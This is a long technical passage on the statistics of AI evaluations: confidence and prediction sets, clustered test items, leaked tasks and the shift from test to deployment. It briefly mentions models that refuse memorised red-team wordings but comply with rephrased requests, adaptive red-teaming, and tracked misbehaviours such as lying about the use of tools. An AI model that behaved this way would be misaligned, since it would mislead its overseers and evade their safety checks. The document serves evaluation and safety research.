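| Benchmark | Questions with no correct answer in 20 attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.4% | 95.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8% | 70.7% |

Coverage missed the target on the three benchmarks where the share of unsolvable questions exceeded α (10%). This is consistent with the theorem. If the correct answer never appears, its rank is infinite. Once this happens for more than about 10% of the calibration questions, q is infinite too, and the only valid 90% set contains every possible answer. The experiments used finite sets instead, which have no guarantee.

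Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to the system's limited ability rather than to faulty calibration, and reports coverage above 96% on the questions that the system solved at least once. But users can't rely on that figure, because they can't tell in advance which questions those are. The MMLU result is also doubtful, because Mouzouni reports average coverage of 97.9% over 100 random splits of the same benchmark, which cannot be right if 15.2% of the questions had no correct answer to include.

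Mouzouni also summarises each system in a single "reliability level", the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer is correct, divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on GSM8K, which corresponds to 474 correct out of 500. This figure is below the true rate on average, but it will exceed the true rate in nearly half of all calibration draws. The exact method gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 93%, which is safer to publish.

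Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first check whether the coverage target is achievable. They draw a fixed number of answers to each calibration question and count the questions with no acceptable answer. If 12 out of 100 have none, they put the minimum achievable risk at 12/101, or 11.9%, so a 90% target is unachievable. The lowest risk their calibration step can guarantee is slightly higher, at 13/101, or 12.9%, because this step, a form of conformal risk control, counts the new case as a miss.

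A developer predicting risk levels should make the same check. If the panel sometimes returns "insufficient evidence" and the list of levels omits this verdict, no prediction set can contain it. If the panel returns it in more than 5% of reviews, 95% coverage is impossible until the developer adds it to the list.

### Grades from automated judges

Conformal prediction can turn an automated grader's single score into a range for the grade that a human would give. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested this with three models that read both images and text. Each model judged 5,717 answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 5, and one person had graded each answer. The researchers calibrated on a random half of the answers and tested on the other half, repeating this ten times with a target of 90% coverage.

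For the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best method achieved 90.0% coverage, but its ranges averaged 3.05 points wide on a scale that spans four points. Aligning the ends with whole grades raised coverage to 98.1% and the average width to 3.60 points. More than two thirds of these ranges covered over three quarters of the scale, so although the guarantee held, a typical range excluded at most one grade.

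The width of the ranges depended heavily on the task, from 2.08 points for judging the visual appeal of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. On a separate set of image captions, where each label was an average over at least three people, the same judge and method gave ranges only 0.68 points wide, 4.5 times narrower, with coverage still about 90%. Kumar and colleagues credit both the clearer task and the better labels. Because both changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much adding human graders would help on its own. Noisy labels are still a real concern for dangerous capability tests, since the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed with one another.

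A judge can rank answers fairly well and still be unable to grade them. LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated best with human grades on questions about charts (0.51), yet the ranges for those questions were 3.08 points wide. Such a judge could help compare two models, but it could not establish whether a model's answers reach a fixed grade.

Here too, coverage was below average for the lowest-quality answers, at 88.9%. LLaVA-Critic scored the worst answers 1.73 points too high on average. Calibrating separately for easy, medium and hard tasks narrowed the whole-grade ranges on easy tasks by 17% and raised coverage on hard ones from 96.7% to 98.2%.

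*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an earlier study of judges that score text, proposes the midpoint of each range as a better estimate than the judge's own score. The midpoint may well be more accurate, but an evaluator who publishes it without the range is reporting only a point estimate.

### Prediction intervals from a statistical model

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, compute prediction intervals without using calibration errors. They assume a few hidden skills explain a language model's scores on all benchmarks. Each skill depends on the model's family, size and amount of training data. The skills determine an expected score on each benchmark, and actual scores vary around it according to a beta distribution. The researchers fitted this framework, with four skills, to the scores of 285 language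 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks.

To predict a new model's score, the method draws plausible values for the framework's parameters, draws a plausible ability for the model's family based on the family's other members, and then draws a score. It repeats this many times, and the prediction interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

They tested the method on models withheld from the data, such as Llama 3 70B, but kept smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, except on GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning benchmarks on which scores do not rise steadily with model size.

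Unlike the basic conformal method, this approach doesn't need 19 past forecasts, because it learns from every model and benchmark in the data. It also gives wider intervals where scores are harder to predict, whereas the basic method would apply the same ± 14 points to every forecast in the constructed example.

The framework's coverage depends on its assumptions about skills, families and the spread of scores, and its formulas for parameter uncertainty are accurate only with many families. The test is too small to confirm 95% coverage, because the ten withheld models that Cai and colleagues name come from only six series, and predictions of one model's scores on 12 benchmarks tend to be wrong together. The framework also needs each model's size and amount of training data, which an outside evaluator may not have.

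A developer can combine the two approaches by using the statistical model as the predictor and dividing each past error by half the width of the interval the model gave at the time. Suppose the largest of 19 such ratios is 1.5, and the model now predicts 40% ± 8 points. The 95% conformal set is then 40% ± 12 points, or 28% to 52%. The set is still wider for benchmarks that are harder to predict. If the statistical model's intervals have been too narrow, the past ratios will be large and will widen the set. The coverage guarantee therefore depends on the ratios being exchangeable and no longer on the statistical model being right.

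## Checking that the test results are exchangeable

The guarantees for confidence ranges and prediction sets depend on how the evaluator gathered the data. The exact method needs independent random draws from the task pool, and conformal prediction needs the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones. Many dangerous capability tests meet neither condition, often because some results are near-copies of others, and the ranges are then too narrow.

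### Exchangeable and independent observations

Observations Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ)

If a model attempts three tasks, for example, "pass, fail, fail" must be exactly as likely as "fail, pass, fail" and "fail, fail, pass".

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives sampling without replacement as an example. Suppose a pool has 200 tasks, of which the model can solve 30. The first task drawn has a 15% chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, the second has a 14.6% chance, because 29 of the remaining 199 tasks are solvable, so the draws are not independent. But the probability of drawing a solvable task and then an unsolvable one is 12.8%, the same as for the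 opposite order.

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that links exchangeability back to independence. If an exchangeable sequence could continue forever, its distribution is a mixture of distributions with independent observations. For pass/fail results, this is as if a success rate were drawn at random and each result then occurred independently at that rate.

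If an evaluator picks one family of similar tasks at random and draws all 20 tasks from it, the results are exchangeable, and a conformal set for another task from that family is valid. But the results only give information about that family's success rate, so the exact range can easily miss the rate for the whole pool.

### Picking out the new case

A practical check is to imagine that the evaluator writes a description of the task behind each result on a card, adds a card for the new case, and shuffles them. If an outsider who knows how the test was built could pick out the new card more often than by chance, the cases are not exchangeable.

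The new task has to be exchangeable with the tasks already run. Running any 20 tasks in random order makes them exchangeable with one another, but it doesn't make the next task exchangeable with them. Suppose the 20 tasks in the constructed example are four families of five, each family a set of variations on one scenario. A new task from a large pool would probably belong to a fifth family, so someone shown all 21 tasks in shuffled order could identify it as the only one that doesn't share a scenario with any other.

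| Practice | What gives the new case away | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks from a few templates | It belongs to none of the tested families | Range too narrow |
| Sampling several answers per prompt | It is the only answer to its prompt | Range too narrow |
| Adaptive red teaming | It does not build on earlier attempts | Far fewer trials than prompts |
| Choosing tasks that earlier models failed | It has not passed through the filter | Score too low for the whole pool |
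| Using tasks that leaked into training data | The model has never seen it | Score too high, or too low if the model learned to refuse those tasks |
| Forecasting from older, weaker models | It is the strongest so far | Forecast errors that drift |

The evaluator can also look for patterns in the results. In the constructed example, it would be suspicious if all three successes were in the same family, because a random arrangement puts them together only 3.5% of the time. But this is the most extreme pattern that three successes can form, so a test this small can detect only very strong clustering. Knowing how the tasks were written and chosen is better evidence of exchangeability.

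Drawing tasks at random from an actual list guarantees exchangeability, but such lists are rare. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats METR's 228 tasks as a sample from a task distribution, although METR designed them. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems on a programming site and say that treating them as random draws is an idealisation.

### What counts as one trial

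Before calculating a range, the evaluator has to choose what counts as one independent observation. This trial unit can be a prompt, a task, a task family or a whole red-team campaign.

Kaur gives an example of an ambiguous unit from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. For four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the exact 95% range is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total.

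Kaur points out that a claim about deployment should use the missing rate, because users receive responses, not prompts. Even with the missing count, an evaluator could not treat the 1,640 responses as independent. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the samples for one flagged prompt, far above its overall rate.

In adaptive red teaming, each prompt depends on the previous answer, so the whole campaign, the largest unit, has to count as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate the evidence by counting the prompts separately. Five unsuccessful campaigns of 100 prompts each give a one-sided upper limit of 45% on a campaign's chance of success. Treating the 500 prompts as independent would give a limit of 0.6% per prompt, but that limit would have no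 valid guarantee.

### How many independent tasks a clustered test is worth

The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same family. If a model has a success rate of 15% and ρ = 0.5, then after solving one task it has a 57.5% chance of solving another from the same family.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average of m results from one cluster as

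(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single result. The second part comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of their sum. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the effective sample size.

For four families of five tasks with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 tasks provide about as much information as 6.7 independent ones.

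| ρ | Effective size, 4 families of 5 | Effective size, 10 families of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |

Ignoring the families can seriously weaken the guarantee. A model whose true success rate is exactly 25% gets a one-sided exact limit below the threshold if it solves at most one of 20 tasks. The method is supposed to allow this in at most 5% of tests. It happens in 2.4% of tests if the tasks are independent, but in 17% if they come in four families with ρ = 0.5 and the families' success rates follow a beta distribution.

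Published benchmarks can be even more clustered. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 expert-written rules. Its effective size is about 130 by their estimate, which implies a ρ of about 0.9, so all the questions from one rule together give little more information than a single independent question. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

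Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Across the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the median ρ between runs of the same programming problem was 0.744. Five runs of each of 99 problems therefore gave about as much information as 124 single runs of separate problems. After accounting for this clustering, the researchers could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

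As the number of runs of one task grows, their effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking an automated grader the same question again therefore adds very little information. Even for the least correlated model in one comparison, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

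### Where the design effect breaks down

The design effect corrects a variance, so it fits best with the normal approximation, where it multiplies the margin by its square root. In the constructed example, the margin grows from about 16 to 27 percentage points and the range becomes −12% to 42%, although values below zero are impossible.

Kaur warns against putting the effective size into the exact method, which needs a whole number of independent trials. It is better to report the exact range for the original counts alongside one from a method that models the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each family its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ fixed at 0.5, the beta-binomial 95% range for 3 of 20 is about 1% to 56%, compared with 3% to 38% for independent tasks.

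The shortcut is also unreliable for clean results. Suppose a model with a true harm rate of 1% is tested on 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates, with ρ = 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the model would produce no harmful output 5% of the time. Using the effective size of 158 raises that figure to 20%, while the beta-binomial gives 12%. Kaur notes that clustering always makes a false clean result more likely, but the size of the increase depends on how the success rates vary between templates, not just on ρ.

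ρ is also hard to estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, so an evaluator can't safely use one model's value for another. A stable estimate required 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning.

Miller's clustered standard error uses the results directly, so it doesn't require a value for ρ. For every pair of tasks in the same family, it multiplies their deviations from the average score, then adds up the products. It needs many families to be reliable. In the constructed example, the ordinary standard error is 8 percentage points. Miller's formula gives 13 points if all three successes are in one family but 5 if they are in three different families, as though clustering had made the test more precise.

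Unequal family sizes reduce the effective size further. For an ordinary average over tasks, m should be the family size averaged over tasks rather than over families. If the 20 tasks were one family of 17 and three single tasks, m would be 14.6 and the effective size at ρ = 0.5 would be only 2.6.

### Using one task per family

The simplest remedy with a full guarantee is to keep one randomly chosen task from each family and apply the exact method to those tasks. This requires the families to be independent draws, but it doesn't require an estimate of ρ. In the constructed example, it leaves four tasks. Even if the model failed all four, the one-sided upper limit would be 53%, and with one success it would be 75%.

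Averaging the scores within each family uses all the data but doesn't help much here. The four averages are independent scores between 0 and 1, for which Hoeffding's formula gives an upper limit of 76%. With one task per family, getting the limit below 25% takes at least 11 families with no successes. An evaluator who can afford 20 tasks should therefore use 20 different scenarios rather than five versions each of four scenarios.

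If the families differ in size, taking one task from each also changes the quantity being estimated, because a family of two then counts as much as a family of 50. That may suit a policy if each family represents one kind of attack, but the evaluator should choose it deliberately. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks in 79 families, weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so larger families count for more, but less than in proportion to their size. It computes its ranges by resampling whole families. These ranges are approximate and need a fair number of families.

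### Prediction sets for grouped data

Prediction sets need a similar correction. Suppose an evaluator wants to use a transcript's automated grade to produce a prediction set for the grade an expert would give it. The calibration data are 60 transcripts, ten from each of six tasks, and the next transcript comes from a seventh task. The errors in the 60 automated grades are not exchangeable with the error in the new one, although 60 exchangeable errors would be more than enough for 95% coverage.

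Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predicting a case in a new group from predicting another case in a group that already has data. Ordinary conformal prediction within the group works when the group has data. For a new group, their simplest method draws one case from each old group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to those cases. If the groups are six tasks, the highest coverage this method can guarantee is 6/7, or 86%.

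Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, found a way to use all the cases. Their condition, hierarchical exchangeability, has two parts: the groups are exchangeable with one another, and so are the cases within each group. The method works as follows:

1. With K calibration groups, give each group a weight of 1/(K + 1) and divide it equally among the group's cases.
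2. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite error, which stands for the new group.
3. Sort the errors and add up the weights until they reach 1 − α. The error at that point is q, the margin for the new prediction.

With six tasks and ten transcripts from each, every transcript has a weight of 1/70. For 80% coverage, the weights must total at least 56/70, so q is the 56th smallest of the 60 errors. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 49th. For 90% coverage, the weights must total at least 63/70, but the 60 transcripts total only 60/70, so q is infinite. For 95% coverage, the minimum is now 19 groups instead of 19 cases, however many transcripts each group contains.

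Lee and colleagues compared four methods by simulation, with a target of 80%.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random case per group | 80% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Average of the groups' error distributions | 73% with 10 groups, 78% with 50 | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| Separate margins within and between groups | 80% | 89.4% | 96.3% |
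| Group weights | 80% | 85.5% | 81.3% |

With 50 groups, the group-weighted sets had about the same average width as the sets from one case per group, but their width varied less because the method uses all the data. The sets from separate margins were about 65% wider. Dunn and colleagues also proposed repeatedly drawing one case per group and combining the results. They could prove only 1 − 2α coverage for this method, but Lee and colleagues later proved the full 1 − α.

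Evaluators often have a few expert grades from the new task by the time they need a prediction, but the original group-weighted method cannot use them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by picking one old group at random, assigning its size to the new group and removing it from the calibration data. The method then uses about half of the early grades to adjust the predictions for the new group and the rest to help set the margin. The guarantee requires that a group's size is unrelated to how its cases behave. This condition would fail if evaluators collected more transcripts for the tasks that graders found difficult.

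### Calibrating on some groups and testing on others

Zhou and Wang also measured how much grouping can matter for their detector, which must keep its error rate on the cases it decides itself within a set limit. They created six synthetic groups, in which between 5% and 45% of cases were errors, and split the data in two ways, 100 times each. Random splits put all six groups in both the calibration and the test data, while splits by group put three groups in the calibration data and the other three in the test data. The guarantee allows up to 10% of runs to exceed the limit.

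| Method and error budget | Over budget, random splits | Over budget, splits by group | Over budget, splits by group with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Exact, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Because the methods and the pool of data were the same, the difference comes from the broken assumption and not from the bounds. The repair computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest. With the exact method and a 10% budget, it cut the share of cases the detector could decide from 62% to 2%, so a person would have to review almost everything. It also has no formal guarantee for new groups.

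The overruns came from a few difficult groups. In a test on images from seven AI generators, Zhou and Wang calibrated on four generators and tested on the other three, with a 20% budget. The exact method never exceeded the budget when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the budget in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. An automated grader calibrated on chemistry and hacking transcripts could fail in the same way on virology, if virology is harder to grade.

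When the evaluator has data from every group that will matter, calibrating each group separately is valid and less drastic than applying the strictest threshold to all of them. For 95% prediction sets in five domains, this requires experts to grade at least 95 transcripts, 19 in each domain.

### Selected and leaked tasks

Developers often keep only the tasks that earlier models failed, so that a test does not become too easy. Suppose two equally good models have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Dropping the tasks that the older model solved leaves about 50, all of which it failed, so its score is zero. The newer model solves about half of them, which looks like a large advance. Running the older model again would reveal the mistake here, because it would also solve about half. But if the two models reliably succeed on different tasks, the older model would fail the remaining tasks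 again, and the mistake would stay hidden. It is safer to filter with a third model that is not part of the comparison.

Filtering also changes which tasks the score describes. If the model solves 15% of the remaining tasks and would have solved 60% of an equal number of discarded ones, its rate over the original pool is 37.5%, above the 25% threshold. The range from the filtered test is still valid for tasks that pass the same filter, but to get a range for the original pool, the evaluator also needs results from a random sample of the discarded tasks.

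Leaked tasks usually raise the score, since the model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. The score can also be too low if a developer's safety training included the red-team prompts, because the model may refuse those wordings but comply with others. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and only the second protects against an attacker who rephrases the request.

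An evaluator can look for leaks by comparing scores on published and unpublished tasks of the same kind. Another check is to change a task so that the old answer becomes wrong. De Silva and colleagues did this by inverting the conditions in their questions, and the leading model still chose the original answer 63% of the time. They attribute this to pattern-matching rather than to leaked questions. In either case, the score on the original questions is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a new one.

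### Forecasting the newest model

If each model in a series is stronger than the last, the scores are not exchangeable, because the newest model can be identified from its score. Conformal prediction needs only the forecast *errors* to be exchangeable, so a forecast that follows the trend closely enough can solve the problem. The coverage guarantee fails if the errors drift as well. If every forecast misses by more than the one before, a set based on the largest of 19 past errors never contains the true score, despite its nominal coverage of 95%.

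Evaluators have good reason to expect drift, since a new model may be trained with a different method, use more computing power per answer or have better tools during the test. They also replace old tests when models start to solve everything in them. Models from the same developer also share data and methods, so 19 past models from three developers are clustered. For a model from a fourth developer, the group-weighted method could guarantee at most 75% coverage, even if the developers were exchangeable.

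Bryant and Liu deal with part of this by calibrating on practice forecasts that, like the real ones, predict larger training runs from smaller ones. For small language models trained on children's stories, their formula's typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.076 for runs left out at random and 0.183 for the runs that used the most computing power. Margins based on the errors for the randomly chosen runs would have been less than half as wide as they needed to be. The errors for the largest runs were bigger than those for the randomly chosen runs on five of the nine datasets and smaller on the other four, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction.

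Practice forecasts should also extrapolate as far as the real one. If the next model will use three times as much computing power as any earlier model, the developer should practise on threefold jumps, though a short history contains only a few. Such practice can correct for the extra difficulty of predicting beyond the data, provided that forecasting stays about as hard as it was. It can't correct for an unprecedented change, such as a new training method, because forecast errors from before the change don't show how large the errors will be after it.

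A developer can check for drift by listing the errors in date order. If the three most recent of 19 errors are also the three largest, chance is a poor explanation, because only one in 969 random orders would produce that pattern. Finding no pattern is much weaker evidence that the errors are exchangeable, because the next model may be the first to break the trend. After a clear break, the old errors no longer support a guarantee, and a new 95% set needs 19 forecasts from after the break. Until then, the developer can report how many recent scores fell within the sets the same procedure would have produced, but cannot guarantee coverage for the next score.

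## Carrying the result from test to deployment

A range from a well-drawn test applies to the pool of tasks it sampled, but officials usually care about deployment, where other people choose the inputs and may have other tools. A difference between test and deployment conditions is called a distribution shift.

### Why a clean test alone sets no limit

A clean test result sets no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the test rate to the deployment rate. Kaur gives the example of a hypothetical model that produces harmful output on only one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all the inputs in deployment. The model will pass test after test, and the upper limit on its harm rate for test prompts will be low and correct, but it will cause harm almost every time in deployment.

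Kaur also compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity in meaning of 0.19 with one another but only 0.055 with the real queries. A measure based on word frequencies gave almost the same figures, 0.18 and 0.057. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not cover ordinary use.

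This shows only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, which they were never designed to do. They might resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic, so people outside the AI companies can't easily check. The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built one of its safety tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic.

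### Reweighting the test

The most direct repair assumes that test and deployment differ only in how often each kind of input occurs, while the model's success rate on each kind stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Each task then gets the weight

w = (share of this kind of task in deployment) / (share in the test)

and the estimated success rate in deployment is Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where xᵢ is the score on task i. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

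Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 10 of them network intrusions, and the evaluator expects the ratio of intrusions to other tasks to be five times as high among attackers' attempts as in the test. Each intrusion gets a weight of 5 and each other task a weight of 1. If the model solves 6 of the 10 intrusions and 9 of the 90 other tasks, its raw score is 15%. Its weighted score is (5 × 6 + 9)/(5 × 10 + 90), or 27.9%, which is over a 25% threshold.

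Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few tasks. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 140²/340, so the 100 tasks give about as much precision as 58 equally weighted ones. The 95% margin of error from the normal approximation grows from 7 percentage points to nearly 12.

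Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to reweight prediction sets too. Each past error counts in proportion to its weight w, and so does the infinite error that stands for the new case. If 19 past cases each have a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 5, the infinite error gets 5/24 of the total weight, so no finite set can guarantee more than 79% coverage. With equal weights, 19 past cases would be enough for 95%.

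One test used 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary sets covered 90.2% of new cases without a distribution shift and 82.2% with one. Reweighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split.

That variation matters to a developer who has only one calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the guarantee for a particular calibration set depends on the part of deployment where the weights are largest. For 95% coverage, that part is the most heavily weighted 5% of cases. In the example, intrusions make up 36% of deployment, so all of that 5% would be intrusions. Their weight is 3.6 when the weights are scaled to average 1 over the test, so 100 calibration cases would count as only about 28 for this guarantee.

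A large weight does less damage when its group is very small. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the calibration data to about 1% of deployment, so its weight is 21. Because the group is much smaller than 5% of deployment, the calibration set loses a factor of about 5 instead of 21.

All these figures depend on correct weights. Pournaderi cites Lei and Candès's result that, with weights again scaled to average 1, errors in the weights lower average coverage by at most half the average size of the errors. In the example, an evaluator who ignored the shift and weighted every case equally could lose up to 26 percentage points of average coverage.

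Reweighting can also fail without visible signs when a few cases carry most of the weight. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated how often language models fail in rare ways by sampling 1,024 answers from an altered model and reweighting them. At one setting, the median error over 35 kinds of failure was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a neighbouring setting, a single answer had accounted for 99.1% of the estimate for the same kind of failure, and the sample that gave the low estimate happened not to include that answer.

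### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

An evaluator who cannot list the kinds of input in deployment can instead state how much deployment might differ from the test overall. The usual measure is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in the test and its probability in deployment. For example, if intrusions make up 10% of the test and 36% of deployment, d is at least 0.26.

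The average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most d, a standard fact that *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses to bound lost coverage. So

success rate in deployment ≤ success rate on the test pool + d

If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 13.9%. Allowing for a distance of 0.10 between test and deployment raises the limit to 23.9%, still below a 25% threshold. The limit stays below the threshold for any distance up to 0.11, and an official may find that figure easier to judge than a single assumed distance.

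Adding ten points is acceptable when the threshold is 25%, but not when the harm is rare. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper limit is 0.57%, which the same allowance would raise to 10.6%. A limit on the *ratio* is better in that case. If no kind of input is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate is at most B times the test rate. With B = 5, the AdvBench limit becomes 2.9%. The same ratio would raise 13.9% to 70%, so a limit on the distance is better for common harms.

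According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), a prediction set with coverage β under test conditions keeps coverage of at least β − d at a distance of d, or zero if that is negative. A 95% set therefore guarantees 85% at a distance of 0.10. A developer can compensate by starting with higher coverage, for instance by computing a 95% set to guarantee 90% at a distance of 0.05. But if d is 0.05 or more, only the set that contains every outcome still guarantees 95% coverage.

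*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for small changes to every case as well as large changes to a few. In the earlier forecasting example, the largest of 19 errors was 14 percentage points and the second largest was 9. Suppose the developer allows every error to grow by 3 points and 5% of cases to change in any way. The 90% set then uses the largest error plus 3 points instead of the second largest error, so a forecast of 40% gives a range of 23% to 57% instead of 31% to 49%.

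Past cases may also differ from one another, for example because the test changed over the years. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer gives to past case i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when case i and the new case trade places. If the cases are independent and the distributions of case i and the new case are a distance t apart, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

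Suppose a developer has 40 graded transcripts. Twenty come from an old version of the test, at a distance of 0.10 from the new case, and twenty come from the current version, at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10.2 percentage points, so a 95% set would guarantee only about 85% coverage. If the developer gives the old transcripts zero weight, coverage could fall by up to 1.9 points, and the set would guarantee 93%. Discarding half the data gives a better guarantee here because 20 cases are still enough for a 95% set.

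The developer must choose these weights without looking at the data, so the choice relies on judgement about which cases are still relevant. Barber and colleagues point out that their method keeps its full coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, whereas the method of Tibshirani and colleagues has no guarantee if its weights describe a shift that did not happen. For a single change between test and deployment, though, subtracting d gives a tighter bound, because 2t − t² is nearly twice t.

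### Evidence for the weights or the distance

For ordinary use, a developer can estimate weights by sorting a random sample of its usage logs into kinds of request, without grading the responses. The developer does need to grade some responses to check the other half of the assumption, that the model behaves the same way on each kind of input in deployment as in the test. Weighting cannot account for a kind of input that the test left out, because there is no result to weight.

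Weights are harder to choose for misuse, because a company's records of banned accounts cover only the attackers it caught, who are probably less skilled than the ones it missed. The weights for a test of weapons capabilities therefore rest mostly on expert judgement, so it makes sense to try several sets and see whether the conclusion changes.

Evidence about the distance between test and deployment inputs usually gives a lower limit but not an upper one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the formulas for both distributions. But any program that tries to tell test inputs from deployment inputs gives a lower limit. If it flags 60% of test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs as tests, the distance is at least 0.40, so an assumed distance of 0.10 is too small. If the program finds no difference,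 the distance could still be greater than 0.10.

However, the relevant distance may be much smaller. Barber and colleagues show that their bound also holds for distances between sets of forecast errors, which cannot be larger than distances between the full data. A change in topic or layout that does not affect the errors therefore does not reduce coverage.

Past shifts are a more useful guide. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate from existing data how large a future shift to expect and widen the prediction sets to allow for it. They tested this on image benchmarks, including newly collected versions of well-known ones. An AI developer could do the same with a record of earlier forecasts and what happened after each release.

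### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has started to build such a record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid most of the shift by testing on real conversations. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
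3. Use an automated grader to count each kind of misbehaviour, and treat its frequency as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. Across the last three releases, this gave 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and a forecast can correlate well by getting their order roughly right.

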